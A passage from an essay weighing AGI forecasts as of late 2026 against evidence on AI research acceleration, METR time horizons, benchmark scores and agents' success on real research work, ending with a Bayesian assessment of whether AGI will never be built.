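| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) | Only AI research, under supervision |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Only AI research |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | AGI without physical work |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 (median) | Passes four tests but need not do a job |
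| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 (median) | Passes four harder tests, one of them physical |

Most of these milestones are narrower than AGI. A machine could replace every researcher at OpenAI and still be unable to run a primary school. Forecasters who expect AGI to follow soon after such a machine assume it would quickly invent whatever was missing.

Other forecasts do use the term "AGI". Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg of Google DeepMind raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Legg has long defined AGI modestly, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* ends its latest list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether that prediction can be scored, complains that it doesn't define AGI. The Forecasting Research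 Institute's panel, which had a demanding definition, gave 2050 as its median year if AGI arrives this century.

Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in giving their 2027 date, so their forecast is compatible with the abandonment claim. Someone could accept the forecast and still expect governments to impose a permanent ban before that date.

Recent experience favours people who forecast early dates for AGI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had expected progress to be slower than it was, as had AI researchers to a somewhat lesser degree. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18. For example, Dario Amodei said in March 2025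 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In October 2025 he said that this was already true within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with, but nobody has shown that it was true of code in general. Forecasts over longer periods have done worse. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

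### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The November forecasts moved mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which implies that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by:

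1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This surprised Lifland and colleagues, because even in their most aggressive forecast three months earlier, the chance of a multiplier that high by November was less than 4%.

But the 1.9 depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If AI caused the same share of that smaller acceleration, its multiplier would be 1 + 0.8 × 0.4, or about 1.3. That is roughly what the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year (1.15 to 1.3), according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. So whether the report is surprising depends on which models METR counts.

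Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reasons METR gave for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Employees who write code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish, so their overall productivity may rise by less.

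The cause is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that some of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both findings could be right, because companies can also spend more on staff, data and small experiments. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. If their invention caused a single jump, the pace could slow again.

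Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence might help competitors. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried about the trend, also asked for far more concrete evidence.

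Until this autumn, sceptics could say that no laboratory had shown a sustained doubling in the speed of its research. They can still say that one year is a short time and that the estimate is uncertain, but their argument is weaker than it was. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the trend in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods start from the same company's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In the blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi takes the danger very seriously but still puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%.

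### Time horizons and their ceiling

The other main evidence for early dates is METR's series of time horizons. METR gives an AI system software and research tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to days, and records which ones it completes. It then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, and *β* controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the system succeeds half the time, so *H* is its 50% time horizon. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system can work for five hours without a mistake, or that it spends five hours on a task.

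In January, METR (2026) estimated the horizon at about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. These rates depend partly on which tasks METR includes. When METR revised the set, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, which made the recent trend steeper.

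The tasks also limited how long a horizon METR could measure. Of the 228 in the January set, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Once a model can do nearly every task in the set, its horizon is too long for the set to measure. The range for Opus 4.5 already ran from under three hours to more than 12. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

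METR has since added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*) reports that GPT-6 Astra and similar models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. So the trend continued after METR added the longer tasks. It might well have stopped if the earlier growth had come from exhausting an easy set of tasks.

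### Puzzles and mathematics

In the spring of 2025, a common argument against early AGI was that models got almost nothing right on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that ordinary people can solve. One sceptic noted that GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all scored 0.0%, and concluded that there was no trend towards AGI to extrapolate. In February 2026, Google reported a verified score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

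The mistake was to assume that a score of zero meant no progress. If a puzzle takes ten steps and any error ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right half the time will solve 0.1% of such puzzles. At 70% per step it will solve 2.8%, at 90% it will solve 35%, and at 95% it will solve 60%. A model can therefore improve a great deal before its score rises much. The designers had also chosen puzzles that were hard for existing models, so low scores were to be expected just after the launch. But the sceptic was right that even a perfect score would not make a system AGI.

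On ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, the best score rose even faster, from 0.5% in March 2026 to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. People can solve all the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with different software, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model remembers. ARC Prize, which runs the test, treats 62.7% as the fair score for comparing Astra with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. But the distinction between the model and the software around it doesn't matter to a user who just wants the games solved.

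FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of problems that would challenge research mathematicians. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored about 98% on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and revised the set between the two tests. But the corrections can't explain most of the increase.

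Models have also begun to contribute to new mathematics. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof, written with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof filled more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finished a series of independent checks by November 27, and that the main ones succeeded. Mathematicians have yet to absorb the result, and the Clay Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not recognised it. Claude has since cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

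If the proof holds up, it will be very hard to argue that machines can only repeat their training data. The proof is much weaker evidence of how they would perform in most jobs, where no program can check every step.

### What happens on real research

The sceptics' best recent evidence comes from work that can't be checked automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two pieces of unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. These cases show that an agent can complete every technical step of a project without producing research that a specialist would accept, though two cases can't establish a success rate, and newer models might do better.

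METR's November tests support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that a developer training a model can run a program thousands of times and reward every version that passes its tests, but may not learn for a year whether a research direction was a good choice.

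OpenAI has released more detailed figures about everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November sequel to its September report, estimates how often agents succeeded without help on tasks that its researchers gave them:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. In its September report, OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

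Naam argues that such data discredit the famous charts. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

A fixed gap of that size would only delay things. Thirty-three is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be some 18 months behind the benchmark. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. METR's formula allows a rough check. Fitting it to the two success rates for each month, with each task at the middle of its range, gives the following horizons:

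| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents got much better at completing long tasks some of the time, but hardly any more reliable on short ones. The 80% row is far less certain because it extrapolates to tasks much shorter than the two-hour ones in the data, and a small change in the success rates would alter it a lot. But it agrees with Naam's figure for OpenAI.

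The choice of row makes an enormous difference to any forecast. Suppose, as a crude test, that a machine could replace most office workers once it could complete a project that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. Continuing each trend gives these dates:

| Trend | Horizon in autumn 2026 | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | About 40 hours | Mid-2028 |
| OpenAI's work, 50% success | 2.2 hours | Late 2030 |
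| OpenAI's work, 80% success | 16 minutes | 2046 |

These trends may not continue, but they suggest that much of the disagreement between people who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it around 2050 could come from how much reliability they think work requires. An agent that fails half the time is very useful to a mathematician whose computer can reject every bad proof, but close to useless to a hospital where a doctor would have to redo every diagnosis to find the wrong ones.

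Even the slowest of the three trends leads to AGI-like ability within a working lifetime, so Naam's figures support "not soon" and not "never".

### What each argument for "never" predicted

Critics of AI are sometimes accused of raising their standards after AI meets them, and some have. Others never made a prediction that a benchmark could refute. The table lists what each argument implied should still be hard for AI.

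| Argument | What should have stayed hard | What happened | Was it testable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose: minds surpass formal systems | Proving the Gödel statement for one's own mind | Machines prove new theorems, which is a different task | No |
| Searle: running a program isn't understanding | Nothing that anyone can observe | Does not apply | No |
| Dreyfus: computers lack bodies and backgrounds | Informal thinking on any digital computer | Computers recognise faces and translate | Yes, and it failed |
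| Denning: tacit knowledge can't be encoded | Common sense, social skill, performance, culture | Models pass common-sense tests but lack research judgement | Partly, with mixed results |
| Landgrebe and Smith: no adequate model of people | Open conversation, and tests with new kinds of problem | GPT-4.5 passed as human for five minutes; ARC-AGI-3 scores rose to 62.7% | Partly, since nobody fixed what counts as new |
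| Van Rooij and colleagues: learning is intractable | Beating chance at human-like behaviour | GPT-3 beat it easily at guessing words in 2020 | The theorem no; the claim about real systems yes, and it probably failed |
| Dettmers: physical limits end scaling | Improving models by scaling after 2026 or 2027 | No plateau by September 2026 | Yes, and it is still open |
| Whitby: nobody will need human-like conversation | Passing the Turing test | GPT-4.5 passed a short version | Yes, and it failed on that version |
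| Claims from 1994 to 2021 that the search was ending | Keeping people and money on human-level AI | Companies began the largest effort so far | Yes, and they failed |
| A future ban or permanent loss of interest | Nothing technical | Has not happened | Not by any fixed date |

The critics' failed predictions mostly concern specific abilities, and the arguments that remain unrefuted tend not to name any. This is partly because of what the critics chose to claim. Dreyfus risked being proved wrong by saying what digital computers could not do, and he was often right for twenty years. Searle made no such prediction, so sixty more years of progress would not affect his argument.

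Denning's row is now the most interesting one. The physicists Harry Collins studied learned which papers to ignore by talking to colleagues for years, and choosing a research direction takes the same kind of unwritten knowledge. Denning would expect the failures that METR and Kirgis and colleagues found, but so would someone who thinks developers have simply had less practice at training models for judgement. If scores on judgement tasks stay flat through several generations of models while scores on checkable tasks keep rising, Denning's explanation will look much more plausible.

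### How far the evidence should move a belief

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much recent progress should count against "never". Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that AGI will never be built. They think that progress as fast as that of the past two years had a probability of 0.5 if "never" is true and 0.9 if it is false. Their belief should then become:

P(never | progress) = (0.2 × 0.5)/(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.10/0.82 ≈ 12%

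That is a substantial fall, but more than half of the original doubt remains. If they then learn that models still fail at judgement, which they think had a probability of 0.9 if "never" is true and 0.7 otherwise, the figure rises to 15%.

Now suppose that their reason for believing "never" says nothing about progress. Someone who expects a worldwide ban after a disaster should think fast progress equally likely whether or not they are right. With 0.9 in both places, 20% stays at 20%. Applying this to the illustrative figures for the three routes to "never" gives:

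| | Before | Probability of the progress | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is built | 57% | 0.9 | 64% |
| Abandonment | 19% | 0.9 | 21% |
| Impracticality | 19% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Impossibility | 5% | 0.5 | 3% |

The total for "never" falls from 43% to 36%, but abandonment becomes slightly more likely because progress has made the other two routes less likely. Someone who follows AI news closely should therefore give less weight to doubts about whether AGI is possible and relatively more to doubts about whether people will choose to build it.

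Repeating the calculation for every new benchmark would be a mistake. Treating four results as independent, each with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, would lower the 20% to about 2%. But the same models produced the scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, by much the same methods, so each score partly predicts the other, and the two are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

People can also disagree about the 0.5. Landgrebe and Smith could say they always expected machines to master games and formal proofs, since these are logic systems, and raise the figure to 0.85. Their 20% would then fall only to 19%. This answer is legitimate if they stated that expectation in advance. They did say something similar about logic systems in general, but they also expected machines to fail at conversation, so they can't claim that nothing has surprised them.

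### Disagreements about facts and about words

If a machine in 2030 did every office job better than people do, but no robot could fit a kitchen, Lifland and colleagues would say that their forecast of white-collar automation had come true, though late. Dettmers could say that AGI still did not exist. They would agree about what the machine could do, so no experiment would change either person's mind. The argument over whether Astra is already AGI is also largely about words, as is the choice between its scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, since everyone accepts that both are real. Different definitions also explain some of the gap between Legg's 2028 and the expert panel's 2050, because Legg asks for the abilities of a typical person and the panel asked for better than nine in ten professionals.

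Other disagreements are about facts. Todd and Naam use much the same public record, but Todd expects the gains on benchmarks to carry over to ordinary work, while Naam thinks ordinary work is too messy for the charts to predict how well AI will do at it. In a year, they could check their predictions against the success rates that OpenAI and Google have begun to publish. METR and the economists Naam cites disagree about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, and Anthropic probably has most of the data needed to find out.

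The end of 2027 will be an unusually good time to test these forecasts. By then, Lifland and colleagues expect a company to prefer its AI systems to the world's best human researchers, while Dettmers expects scaling to have stopped working. Both could be wrong if models keep improving through 2027 but companies still prefer the best human researchers.
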